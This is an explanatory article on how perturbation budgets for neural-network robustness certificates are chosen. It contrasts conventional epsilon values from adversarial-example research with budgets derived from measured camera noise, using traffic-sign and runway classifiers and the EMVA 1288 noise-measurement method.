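# Deriving perturbation budgets for robustness certificates from measured sensor noise

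## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what is its perturbation budget?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output does not change unacceptably for any input within a stated region around a recorded one. The recorded input is the reference input, and the region is the perturbation budget. For an image classifier, an unacceptable change usually means a different class. Researchers developed certificates mainly in response to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network assigns the wrong class. Builders of automated vehicles could also use certificates to show that a network tolerates errors in its sensor readings. Camera and lidar readings are never exact, because noise, misalignment, dirt and weather disturb them, and a certificate could show that these disturbances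 do not change the network's output unacceptably. This works only if the budget matches the disturbances that occur on the road.

The running example is a traffic-sign classifier. Its input is a 64 × 64 pixel crop from a vehicle camera, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, so it has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 input values. In an 8-bit image, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on this scale is called a grey level. Many papers divide the values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one grey level is 1/255.

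Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, describe a real network with this input format. It sorts German road signs into 43 classes and has about 1.8 million parameters, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory. It classified 96.45% of German test images correctly, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones. These figures are averages over many images, so they don't show whether a small change to a particular image would change its classification.

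### Local robustness

Let *F*(*x*) be the class that the network assigns to image *x*, and let *B*(*x*) be the perturbation budget around *x*. The network is locally robust at *x* if

*F*(*x′*) = *F*(*x*) for all *x′* in *B*(*x*).

A robustness certificate promises that the classifier assigns the same class to every image in a region around one reference image. A single exception refutes the claim, even if camera noise would produce that image only once in a billion years. Testing images one by one cannot prove the claim because there are too many of them. If each of the 12,288 values in the image may stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the region holds 3^12,288 different images, a number with 5,863 digits.

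The condition applies to one *x*, so it guarantees nothing about the next frame. Postovan and Erașcu also define a global version, which requires the condition to hold for every image in a set, but their benchmark checks only the local version because the global check is much larger.

Local robustness does not guarantee a correct answer. A network that mistakes a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign throughout the region is still locally robust. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, addresses this by comparing the output with the true class. It then restates the problem as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the region, where the margin is the network's score for the true class minus its score for another class. If the smallest margin is positive for each of the 42 other classes, the network is certifiably robust at that image.

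### The shape of the budget

The definition does not fix *B*(*x*). In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) leave the choice to the user, assuming that a human observer would put all images in the region in the same class. Their examples of permissible changes include camera imprecision, a bad angle, scratches and weather. This approach bases the region on human judgement, whereas a measured budget would come from the behaviour of sensors and weather. The two can disagree when dense fog hides a sign from a person too, because a region that covers the measured fog would then contain images with no recoverable class.

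Most published certificates use a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance, epsilon, of the reference input. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is the largest change in any single value. In an example from Postovan and Erașcu, epsilon is 10 grey levels, so a value of 24 may lie anywhere from 14 to 34. All the other values can vary by the same amount at the same time, so the region is a box.

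Under the L2 norm, the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so all the values share one budget. On the 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 1.0 permits a change of 255 grey levels in one value, or of about 25 in each of a hundred. If all 12,288 values of the traffic-sign crop change equally, each can change by about 2.3 grey levels. A crop with one value off by 200 grey levels is inside this L2 ball but outside the L-infinity ball of radius 10. If every value is off by 10 instead, the crop is inside that L-infinity ball, but its L2 distance from the reference is about 4.3.

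A parameterised region is the set of all images that a transformation can produce from an image *x* while its parameters stay within stated ranges. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) uses R(γ) for rotation by any angle between −γ and +γ, S(λ) for scaling by a factor between 1 − λ and 1 + λ, and T for horizontal and vertical shifts in pixels. Under R(2°), a point at the middle of the traffic sign crop's edge, 32 pixels from the centre, moves by at most 1.1 pixels. If that point sits on the border between a dark and a light patch, the pixel value there might still change by 150 grey levels or more. A norm ball wide enough to include such a change would include almost any picture, while the parameter range describes the disturbance with one number that an engineer can measure with an angle gauge.

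*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) rates geometric robustness as intrinsically harder to verify than robustness in a norm ball, because pixel values depend on the rotation angle in a highly nonlinear way. A common remedy is to cut the parameter range into many short pieces. The method in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) computes the lowest and highest value of each pixel over each piece, checks the resulting box, and certifies the whole range only if every piece passes. Each box also contains images that no rotation angle produces, so the check is stricter than the claim requires.

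Such ranges can be very small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a camera-motion benchmark, MetaRoom, whose example ranges are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

### How tools produce certificates

Exact solvers, which Li and colleagues call complete, either prove that the region contains no image that the network would classify differently or establish that one exists. Some translate the network into logical constraints or an integer programme. Others use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and settles them one by one. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time of the known exact methods can grow exponentially with network size.

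Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts with the permitted interval for each input value and computes, layer by layer, an interval or a pair of linear functions that is certain to enclose each neuron's output. If the lower bound for the right class is above the upper bounds for all the others, the certificate holds. The enclosures can be wider than the true output ranges, so the method may also end without a verdict. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, show this on a toy network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One choice of linear bounds puts the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves robustness. Another choice, for the same network and region, approximates the activation function more closely but puts the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, which does not prove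 robustness. A failed certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile.

The strongest current tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition by settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of those problems involve small networks or few inputs, and images still take a lot of computation. Ladner and colleagues also report a trial on six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994. One of the six networks sorts small photographs into 200 classes. It classified 41.21% of test images correctly, and the certified share at an epsilon of one grey level was 27.81%.

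Robustness has also been hard to prove for traffic-sign networks. Postovan and Erașcu entered 45 problems in the 2023 competition, using their 64-pixel network and two smaller related networks, with epsilon between 1 and 15 grey levels. Four tools returned answers, but none proved any case robust. Apart from a few wrong or incomplete answers, all were counterexamples, with up to 39 from a single tool.

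Exact solving and bound propagation give deterministic certificates, which means the claim holds with certainty if the mathematics and the software are correct. But the software can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, an established tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume real-number arithmetic while the deployed network runs on finite precision.

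Randomised smoothing works differently and leads to a certificate that holds with stated confidence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier and build a new one from it. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Let *p* be the probability of that class under the noise. If *p* exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere within the L2 radius

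*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the procedure draws samples, 100,000 in most of their experiments, and puts a lower confidence bound in its place. Suppose σ is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and the bound comes out at 0.99. Then *R* = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, or about 148 grey levels. Over the 12,288 values of the traffic-sign crop, that is 1.3 grey levels each if the change is even.

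The certificate's guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the vehicle has to run that classifier, with many noisy copies of the input for each decision, and handle cases where the vote is too close and the procedure abstains. The noise level in the formula, σ, is a design setting unrelated to the camera's own noise. Setting σ = 0.25 adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, far more than the disturbance that the certificate covers. The confidence level, 99.9% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accounts for random error from sampling the noisy copies, not the probability that a real disturbance stays inside the radius.

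*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing beyond L2 balls to parameterised transformations such as rotation. A single tool may issue both deterministic and probabilistic certificates, so anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know which kind it is. For example, NNV normally computes deterministic bounds but has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

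### From the scene to the network's input

All these proofs concern the numbers that enter the network. Several stages lie between a road sign and those numbers, and each adds its own errors.

| Stage | What happens there | Errors that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Light leaves the sign and crosses the air | Fog, rain, low sun, dirt or snow on the sign, stickers |
| Optics and mounting | Windscreen and lens form an image | Blur, distortion, flare, droplets, a camera that points slightly off its nominal direction |
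| Sensor | Pixels collect light, and electronics turn the charge into numbers | Random arrival of photons, electronic noise, differences between pixels, rounding |
| Image pipeline | Processing sets the gain, fills in missing colours (demosaicing), applies a tone curve, removes noise and compresses | Clipping, compression artefacts, changes in the size and spread of earlier errors |
| Crop | A detector cuts out the sign, and software resizes it to 64 by 64 | A misplaced box, interpolation error |

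The order of the processing stages matters for a budget. Noise measured in the sensor's raw readings is measured two stages too early to give an epsilon at the network's input. Demosaicing spreads the error of one pixel over its neighbours, and the tone curve enlarges errors in dark areas relative to bright ones. The crop adds a position error, which is not naturally expressed in grey levels. If the sign is 32 pixels wide in the full frame and the detector's box is off by 2 pixels, resizing the crop to 64 pixels doubles the offset to 4. An engineer can either carry each error forward to the network's input and define a region there, or state it as a parameter range at the stage where it arises and include the later stages in the transformation *T*.

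### Kinds of disturbance

Random sensor noise varies from frame to frame. An engineer can measure its distribution by photographing the same test chart repeatedly, then estimate how often the noise will exceed a given limit.

Unlike noise that changes from frame to frame, a fixed error in an individual camera, such as a 0.3-degree mounting error or a dead pixel, is the same in every frame, so averaging over frames does not remove it. The relevant distribution is how the error varies across the cameras in a fleet, so the data come from the production line and the workshop. If the budget is set at a limit that 99% of cameras meet, one vehicle in a hundred will be outside it on every trip.

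Environmental changes such as fog, dusk or a wet windscreen last for minutes or hours and affect every vehicle in the area. How often they occur depends on place and season. Measurements of visibility or illumination can supply the ranges, though consecutive frames in fog are far from independent.

A deliberate attack has no such frequency, because someone chooses the disturbance. In the setting that Li and colleagues describe, that person knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Past measurements don't limit what an attacker will try next, so a budget against attack has to assume something about the attacker's capabilities. Measurement can justify a budget only for noise, unit errors and the environment. The certificate holds whatever the cause of the disturbance, so an attack that happens to stay inside a measured budget also fails.

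The required size of the measured ranges depends on where the vehicle is meant to drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, and a safety argument uses evidence to support the claim that it is acceptably safe in those conditions. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, sketch how certificates could contribute to that argument by sampling images from the ODD, computing a certified radius for each, and comparing the radii with an acceptance criterion fixed beforehand. The criterion could also serve as a shared requirement for the people who specify the camera and the people who train the network. However, certificates for the sampled images do not cover the images in between. The amount of computation is also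 a practical obstacle, since certifying a thousand images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes a hundred million runs of the network, repeated after every update. Seferis and colleagues find that a tenth or a hundredth of the noisy copies is often enough, though the certified radius is then about 20% smaller.

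## Where do the epsilon values in published work come from?

Most published values of epsilon come from research on deliberate attacks. Researchers chose values that were small enough for a person to overlook the change, that earlier papers had used, or that let a verification tool finish in time. Applied studies of vehicle and aircraft cameras have since used similar round numbers.

### The early values

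In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to make an adversarial example. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value by the same amount in that direction:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

Here *J* is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and *y* the correct class. Every pixel value changes by ε, so the altered image lies at a corner of the L-infinity ball of radius ε.

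The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues uses ε = 0.007 on an ImageNet photograph. They say this is the size of one grey level in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet, the network under attack, has converted the pixel values to real numbers. On a 0-to-1 scale, one grey level is 0.0039, so 0.007 would be nearly two. They also argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences that the sensor or the file format would discard. This argument concerns rounding by the recording equipment, not noise.

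The same paper uses a much larger value for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altured images. A change of that size is plainly visible. The stated justification is that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so the digits stay readable.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Later papers copied these two values more than any others. The team trained networks on attacked images, then published them and challenged others to break them within those limits. They chose the L-infinity ball because earlier work had treated it as a natural way to describe adversarial changes, and they did not derive either value from camera measurements.

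The MNIST value of 0.3 makes sense only for high-contrast images like those in MNIST. On the 0–255 scale, it lets a black pixel rise to about 77 and a white one fall to about 178, so splitting the values at mid-grey would still recover the digit. On a traffic sign photographed at dusk, the digits and their background might be only 40 grey levels apart, and a change of 77 could erase the number.

Other papers describe epsilon in terms of human vision. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner describe the epsilon of the fast gradient sign method as small enough to be undetectable. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack software, notes that a larger epsilon fools the network more often but is easier for a person to notice. Neither description determines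 a particular value for epsilon.

The L2 radii in work on randomised smoothing came about differently. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the proof yields an L2 ball, and the procedure computes the radius instead of taking it as a requirement. Cohen and colleagues then counted how many images reached round-number radii, in steps of 0.5 up to 3.0. On ImageNet, 49% of test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For an image with 224 × 224 × 3 values, a radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by only a third of a grey level if the change is spread evenly.

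The noise level σ and the number of samples also limit these radii. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.95, however robust the classifier is.

### How the values became benchmark settings

A chosen radius can become a standard setting through VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools. Whoever proposes a benchmark picks its networks, images and radii, and the time limits for all its problems can total at most six hours.

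Postovan and Erașcu built their 45 traffic-sign problems from three images per network and five radii: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 grey levels. They explain the number of problems by a six-hour limit, which 45 problems at 480 seconds each fill exactly, but give no reason for the radii. The benchmark's description mentions adversarial examples, occlusion, shade, faded colours and lighting, without converting any of them into grey levels. The same five radii appear in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Kaulen and colleagues list them for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026, still without a reason.

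Even the smallest of these radii, one grey level, was too large for some images. Nine of the 45 problems use this radius and 36 use larger ones. α,β-CROWN found 39 counterexamples in 2023, so at least three must lie within one grey level of the reference image.

Four of the six certifiably trained classifiers in the 2026 competition use CIFAR-10 and were trained with an epsilon of either 2/255 or 8/255. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained for 2/255 classified 83.54% of test images correctly and was certifiably robust on 66.04%, while the same architecture trained for 8/255 reached 57.19% and 35.49%. If a vehicle's camera needed a budget of only two grey levels, training for eight as a precaution could substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

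Benchmark designers also choose problems by difficulty. In the benchmark built from these classifiers, α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds on six of every ten problems, and had failed to finish three of those six within 1,000 seconds. A benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, uses a radius of 1/255. Its designers removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample and those that a simple bound-propagation method could verify. The share of problems that a tool proves in such a benchmark therefore doesn't estimate the share of ordinary images on which the network is robust.

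In a power grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the size of the disturbance depending on whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. They acknowledge that the disturbance does not exactly match physical laws. Adjusting the size this way is reasonable for a contest between tools, which needs problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, but the resulting range is weak evidence of the disturbances that a grid experiences.

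Even a benchmark built on sensor readings can use round numbers. For one such benchmark, Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data. The robustness problems change 2 to 16 input values by 5% to 40%. The benchmark's description does not relate those percentages to the sensors' accuracy.

One benchmark derives its regions from examples. For a network that classifies sentences, the benchmark's designers used software to generate altered versions of each sentence with the same meaning, converted them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Because the variations are software-generated, the boxes don't show how people's wording varies in practice. An engineer could apply the same method to real variation by photographing a traffic sign repeatedly.

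### Two applied studies

The choice of range matters more when a study concerns a particular machine. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines an Airbus prototype that classifies images from a taxiing plane as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The network receives a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, scaled down from 224 × 224. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the team tested its robustness only on those 1,145.

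One paper used three kinds of disturbance. Noise could change each pixel separately by up to epsilon, which was set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. Brightness added the same number to every pixel, up to 0.5 in either direction. Contrast multiplied each pixel's distance from a fixed mean value by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, with γ from 0.1 to 0.9. The paper also checked noise and brightness together.

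For noise and brightness, the analysis finished within its time limit on 1,097 images. With noise of 0.05 alone, the verifier proved 235 of them robust, found counterexamples for 325 and left the rest undecided. With noise of 0.1, it proved 14 robust and found counterexamples for 829. With brightness changes of up to 0.5 alone, it proved 958 robust. For contrast, it proved 839 of the 1,145 images robust at γ = 0.5 and 241 at γ = 0.9.

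Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. The noise region includes adding the same number to every pixel, so a network that is robust to noise of 0.05 is also robust to brightness changes of 0.05. The measured gap is far larger than this requires, since far more images passed at a brightness change of 0.5 than at noise of 0.05. But the gap does not show which disturbance is more likely to cause an error on a runway, because that depends on how large each one becomes in practice.

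The team gives no reason for the ranges. They discuss noise from the sensor, its electronics and poor light, and suggest that knowledge of the camera and noise-reduction software could limit part of it. However, they report no measurement of the noise. Data for such a measurement may have existed, because Airbus had recorded video on 400 flights over two years.

Their search method does make the results useful for someone who measures the camera later. A proof for a large range also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample in a small range also refutes every larger one. The team used this to skip running the verifier for 59% of the noise and brightness checks. The resulting grid shows where the proofs stop for each image, so an engineer with a measured noise limit could look up how many images pass. However, the grid is coarse. The certified share falls from 21% at 0.05 to 1% at 0.1,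 so an engineer who measured a limit of 0.07 would know only that the share is somewhere between those two figures.

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, worked with a small robotic car on a track made of Lego road plates. They collected 385 images and trained a network to find the centre of the track. Its input is a grey image of 112 × 112 pixels, and its output is a pair of coordinates. An unacceptable change therefore cannot mean a different class. Instead, the team required that

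‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies ‖*N*(*x*) − *N*(*x*₀)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where *x*₀ is the reference input, *N* is the network and δ is the largest acceptable shift in the position of the track centre. This definition needs two justified numbers. Measurements of the camera could support ε, but δ depends on how far the car may drift before it leaves the track.

They tried epsilons of 0.001 and 0.01 on the normalised image. If normalised values run from 0 to 1, these are about 0.25 and 2.5 grey levels. For one example image at 0.001, the tool NNV could only narrow the horizontal coordinate to between 9 and 107 and the vertical one to between 19 and 97. At 0.01, both ranges covered the entire image. A second network, trained with the robustness condition as an additional goal, had slightly wider ranges at 0.001 and the same ranges at 0.01, although it had satisfied the condition far more often in tests during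 training.

The wide ranges may mean that the network is sensitive to small changes, as Bukhari and colleagues believe, or that NNV's bounds are loose. The other tools did not settle the question because α,β-CROWN would have needed modification for a network that outputs coordinates, one tool returned no verdict, and three others stopped with errors. The researchers do not explain the two epsilons or report a camera measurement, though they say that suitable input regions are hard to find in practice, except for simple problems with few inputs.

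The L-infinity radii in this section differ by a factor of 300 when expressed in grey levels:

| Application | Source | Published epsilon | Grey levels | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.007 | 1 | Smallest step of an 8-bit image |
| Handwritten digits | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 64 | Pixels nearly all black or white |
| Handwritten digits | Madry and colleagues | 0.3 | 77 | No camera-based reason |
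| CIFAR-10 photographs | Madry and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | No camera-based reason |
| Traffic signs | Postovan and Erașcu | 1 to 15 | 1 to 15 | None stated |
| Runway objects | Elboher and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.2 | 13 to 51 | None stated |
| Lego track | Bukhari and colleagues | 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.3 and 2.6 | None stated |

### The case for a shared convention

A fixed radius lets researchers compare methods. Ladner and colleagues also report that a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255 classified more test images correctly than the narrower one, 85.37% against 83.54%. However, its certified share was lower, 60.28% against 66.04%, and it caused more than twice as many timeouts. If one group had used a radius measured on its own camera and another group had used a different radius, nobody could tell whether the network or the radius explained the difference.

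A conventional epsilon is also easier to justify for attacks than for sensor noise, because no camera test can determine the radius for an attack. A certificate at 8/255 at least rules out every attack within that radius, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓp is the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity. They regard robustness in a norm ball as a minimum requirement for networks in security-critical uses. Attackers have other options, but a network that fails against tiny changes to pixel values is not ready for such uses. They also point to evidence that locally robust networks have other benefits. They argue that proofs of robustness end the cycle in which stronger attacks defeat each new defence, and that a network may not have to lose accuracy to be robust and certifiable.

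These are good reasons to continue research on norm-ball certificates and to require them where an attack is plausible. The minimum-requirement argument is weaker for sensor noise. An attacker will search the ball for even a single harmful image, which noise may almost never produce. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove the camera's noise is dangerous, and passing it doesn't show how often the noise goes outside the ball. The convention also covers only some attacks. A sticker on a traffic sign can change a few hundred pixels by 100 grey levels or more, which is outside every radius in the table.

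### Which reasons bear on sensor noise?

Comparability has no connection with sensor noise. Two laboratories can agree on 8/255 without knowing anything about the camera in a vehicle.

The limits of verification tools determine whether a certificate is feasible, but they don't indicate how large the sensor noise is. If the traffic-sign camera's noise requires a budget of six grey levels and the tool can only handle two, the engineer needs a different network, tool or camera. A certificate with a budget of two would only apply to a camera with less noise than the one in the vehicle.

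A perturbation budget based on what people can't see depends on human eyesight rather than on the sensor. A night photograph can be visibly grainy while the speed limit on the sign remains easy to read, and the classifier should tolerate that grain. In bright light, the camera's noise might be far below what a person would notice, so a budget based on perception would be larger than necessary. Human judgement is still useful for deciding whether a sign remains readable.

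The separation between classes sets an upper limit on any budget, including one derived from measured noise. If two images differ by at most *d* in any value, the image halfway between them is within *d*/2 of both. Suppose the crops of a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign differ by at most 180 grey levels in any value. The L-infinity balls of radius 90 around them then share an image, which no classifier can assign to both classes. On the 0-to-1 scale, a uniform mid-grey picture is within 0.5 of every possible image, so no classifier can be robust at that radius on images from two different classes. This limit doesn't determine how large a budget must be to cover the noise.

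Only one of these reasons, the step size of an 8-bit image, describes part of the sensor's error. Rounding to the nearest grey level changes a value by at most half a level, so an epsilon of 1/255 covers it if nothing later in the image pipeline enlarges the error. Electronic noise and the random arrival of light add further error, and the amount depends on the camera, its settings and the scene.

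## How is camera noise measured and carried through to the network's input?

A camera pixel collects electrons released by light, and the number varies from frame to frame even when nothing in the scene moves. An engineer can measure this variation in the sensor's raw readings by photographing an evenly lit surface twice at each of many light levels. EMVA Standard 1288 (European Machine Vision Association, 2021) describes the method. The engineer must then calculate how gain, the tone curve and other stages of the image pipeline change the noise before it reaches the traffic-sign classifier.

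### Where the noise comes from

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel during an exposure is random. The number of electrons the pixel collects follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For a mean of *S* electrons, this photon shot noise has a standard deviation of √*S*, which is about 32 electrons (3%) for a mean of 1,000 and 4.5 electrons (22%) for a mean of 20. A better sensor can collect more of the light but cannot remove this noise.

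The circuits that read out and amplify the charge add read noise, which has the same size at every signal level. The variances of independent errors add up, so with a read noise of *r* electrons the total is

σ² = *S* + *r*².

A read noise of 3 electrons barely affects a signal of 1,000 electrons, raising the standard deviation from 31.6 to 31.8, but it raises the standard deviation of a 20-electron signal from 4.5 to 5.4.

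Heat also releases electrons (the dark current), and their number grows with exposure time. A camera can subtract their average number but not their random variation, whose variance again equals that average. If a sensor produces 10 electrons per pixel per second at 25 °C and the rate doubles every 8 degrees, a 30-millisecond exposure at 65 °C collects about 10 electrons. This adds slightly more variance than the read noise of 3 electrons, whose variance is 9. EMVA's previous release assumed a fixed doubling interval. The current one does not, because many modern sensors don't follow one, and it makes measurements at several temperatures optional.

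Rounding the amplified signal to a whole number (quantisation) adds a variance of 1/12 of a squared step, because every error up to half a step is equally likely.

Pixels on the same chip also differ from one another. Dark signal nonuniformity (DSNU) is the spread of their readings without light. Photo response nonuniformity (PRNU) is the spread of their sensitivity, as a percentage of the signal. Engineers often call both fixed-pattern noise, a name EMVA considers misleading because the pattern does not vary over time. Some sensors have whole rows or columns that read too high or too low, so a crop can contain 64 values with the same error.

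EMVA adds both kinds of nonuniformity to the variance:

σ² = *S* + *r*² + DSNU² + (PRNU · *S*)² + quantisation.

With a PRNU of 0.5%, the spread in sensitivity is 5 electrons at a signal of 1,000 electrons, much smaller than the random noise of 32 electrons. At 9,000 electrons, the spread is 45 electrons and the random noise is 95. Combining the two is appropriate for a pixel picked at random. For a particular camera, the nonuniformity is a constant offset at each pixel, which an engineer can measure and subtract.

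### The photon transfer measurement

EMVA's linear model describes the step from electrons to numbers with a single gain factor *K*, in digital steps per electron. If μ is the mean reading and μ_dark the mean reading without light, the variance of a reading is

σ_y² = *K*²*r*² + 1/12 + *K*(μ − μ_dark).

The last term comes from shot noise. Light that releases *S* electrons raises the mean reading by *KS* and the variance by *K*²*S*, so the variance grows *K* times as fast as the mean. A plot of variance against mean is therefore a straight line with slope *K*, and the height at which it starts gives the read noise. The measurement goes as follows:

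1. The tester usually removes the lens and lights the sensor evenly. EMVA recommends an integrating sphere, a hollow white ball that scatters light in all directions, and a variation in brightness of no more than 3% across the sensor. The camera has to reach a stable temperature first.
2. The tester sets the gain as low as possible and the offset just high enough that fewer than about 0.5% of the pixels read zero in the dark. If many readings were cut off at zero, the noise would appear smaller than it is.
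3. The tester takes two frames at each of at least 50 exposures between darkness and saturation, and two dark frames at every exposure time.
4. For each exposure, the mean of both frames gives the signal. Subtracting one frame from the other cancels the fixed differences between pixels. The variance of the result, divided by two, is the random variance of a single frame.
5. A straight-line fit from zero to 70% of saturation gives *K*. If the local slope differs from *K* by 3% or more on average, the linear model does not apply.
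6. The dark frames give the read noise. The tester subtracts 1/12 from their variance, takes the square root and divides by *K*.

EMVA illustrates the method with a simulated 12-bit camera that has a *K* of 0.1, a dark noise of 30 electrons and a PRNU of 0.5%. At a reading of 2,000 steps above dark, a pixel holds 20,000 electrons. Shot noise contributes a variance of 200 and dark noise 9, for a total of 209 and a standard deviation of about 14.5 steps. The difference between two frames has a variance of 418, which is halved to recover the 209. Measuring the variance across a single frame would also include the PRNU, whose standard deviation of 10 steps adds 100 to the variance and so overstates it by nearly half.

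Two frames are enough to estimate the variance because the calculation averages over all the pixels. For a sensor with a million pixels, the statistical uncertainty of the variance is about 0.14%. Mapping the fixed pattern takes more frames, typically 100 to 500 in darkness and as many at half saturation, to average out the random noise.

*Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) uses a faster method that fits a similar curve to one raw photograph of a chart with 36 grey patches. Koren founded Imatest, which sells software and charts for testing cameras. For a 24-megapixel camera, the fitted coefficients imply that full scale corresponds to about 33,000 electrons, with a dark noise of 5.4 electrons and a PRNU of 0.54%. The dark noise figure includes both DSNU and read noise, because a single photograph cannot separate them. The slides for the same work add a second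 measurement, taken about three months later with a different chart. Dark noise was 3% lower, which Koren attributes to temperature, and the other two coefficients changed by less than 2%.

Koren also explains how to convert EMVA results into these coefficients, but the formula squares the number of dark-current electrons, whereas EMVA adds the number itself. Ten electrons would therefore contribute 100 to the variance instead of 10. Only EMVA's version follows from Poisson statistics, and the difference is large on a hot sensor.

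Koren tested whether a measurement in good light also predicts the noise in poor light, which matters for a vehicle that drives at night. The test divided the brightness of a simulated image by 32, added the modelled noise and multiplied by 32 again. It then compared the result with a real photograph using information capacity, the amount of information a pixel can convey about an edge with a contrast of four to one. In both the real and the simulated images, information capacity fell from about 3.3 bits per pixel in good light to about 1 bit in poor light, where the two differed by about 12%. This supports the model for typical noise but does not test the rare large errors that a perturbation budget also has to allow for.

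The linear model requires noise to be independent across pixels. According to EMVA, demosaicing, denoising and edge sharpening break this condition, so the method works only on raw data. A companion document, Release 4 General, covers cameras with a nonlinear response or built-in processing. Jähne explains in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that the linear model is inadequate for a growing number of cameras.

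### What the automotive standard adds

The linear method is often not enough for vehicle cameras. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, has issued Standard 2020-2024 for the image quality of automotive cameras. Its working group had judged that EMVA 1288 and similar standards did not adequately cover fisheye lenses, high dynamic range or wide temperature ranges. Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists noise as one of seven performance indicators, along with flare, geometric calibration, dynamic range, sharpness, flicker and contrast.

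*A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk, 2022) describes how the P2020 noise tests, then in draft, differ from earlier ones. Most of the methods come from existing standards, but the conditions and procedures are adapted to fisheye lenses, high dynamic range (HDR) scenes, extended temperature ranges and near-infrared light. The tests also handle the 16- to 32-bit data that sensors produce in HDR mode.

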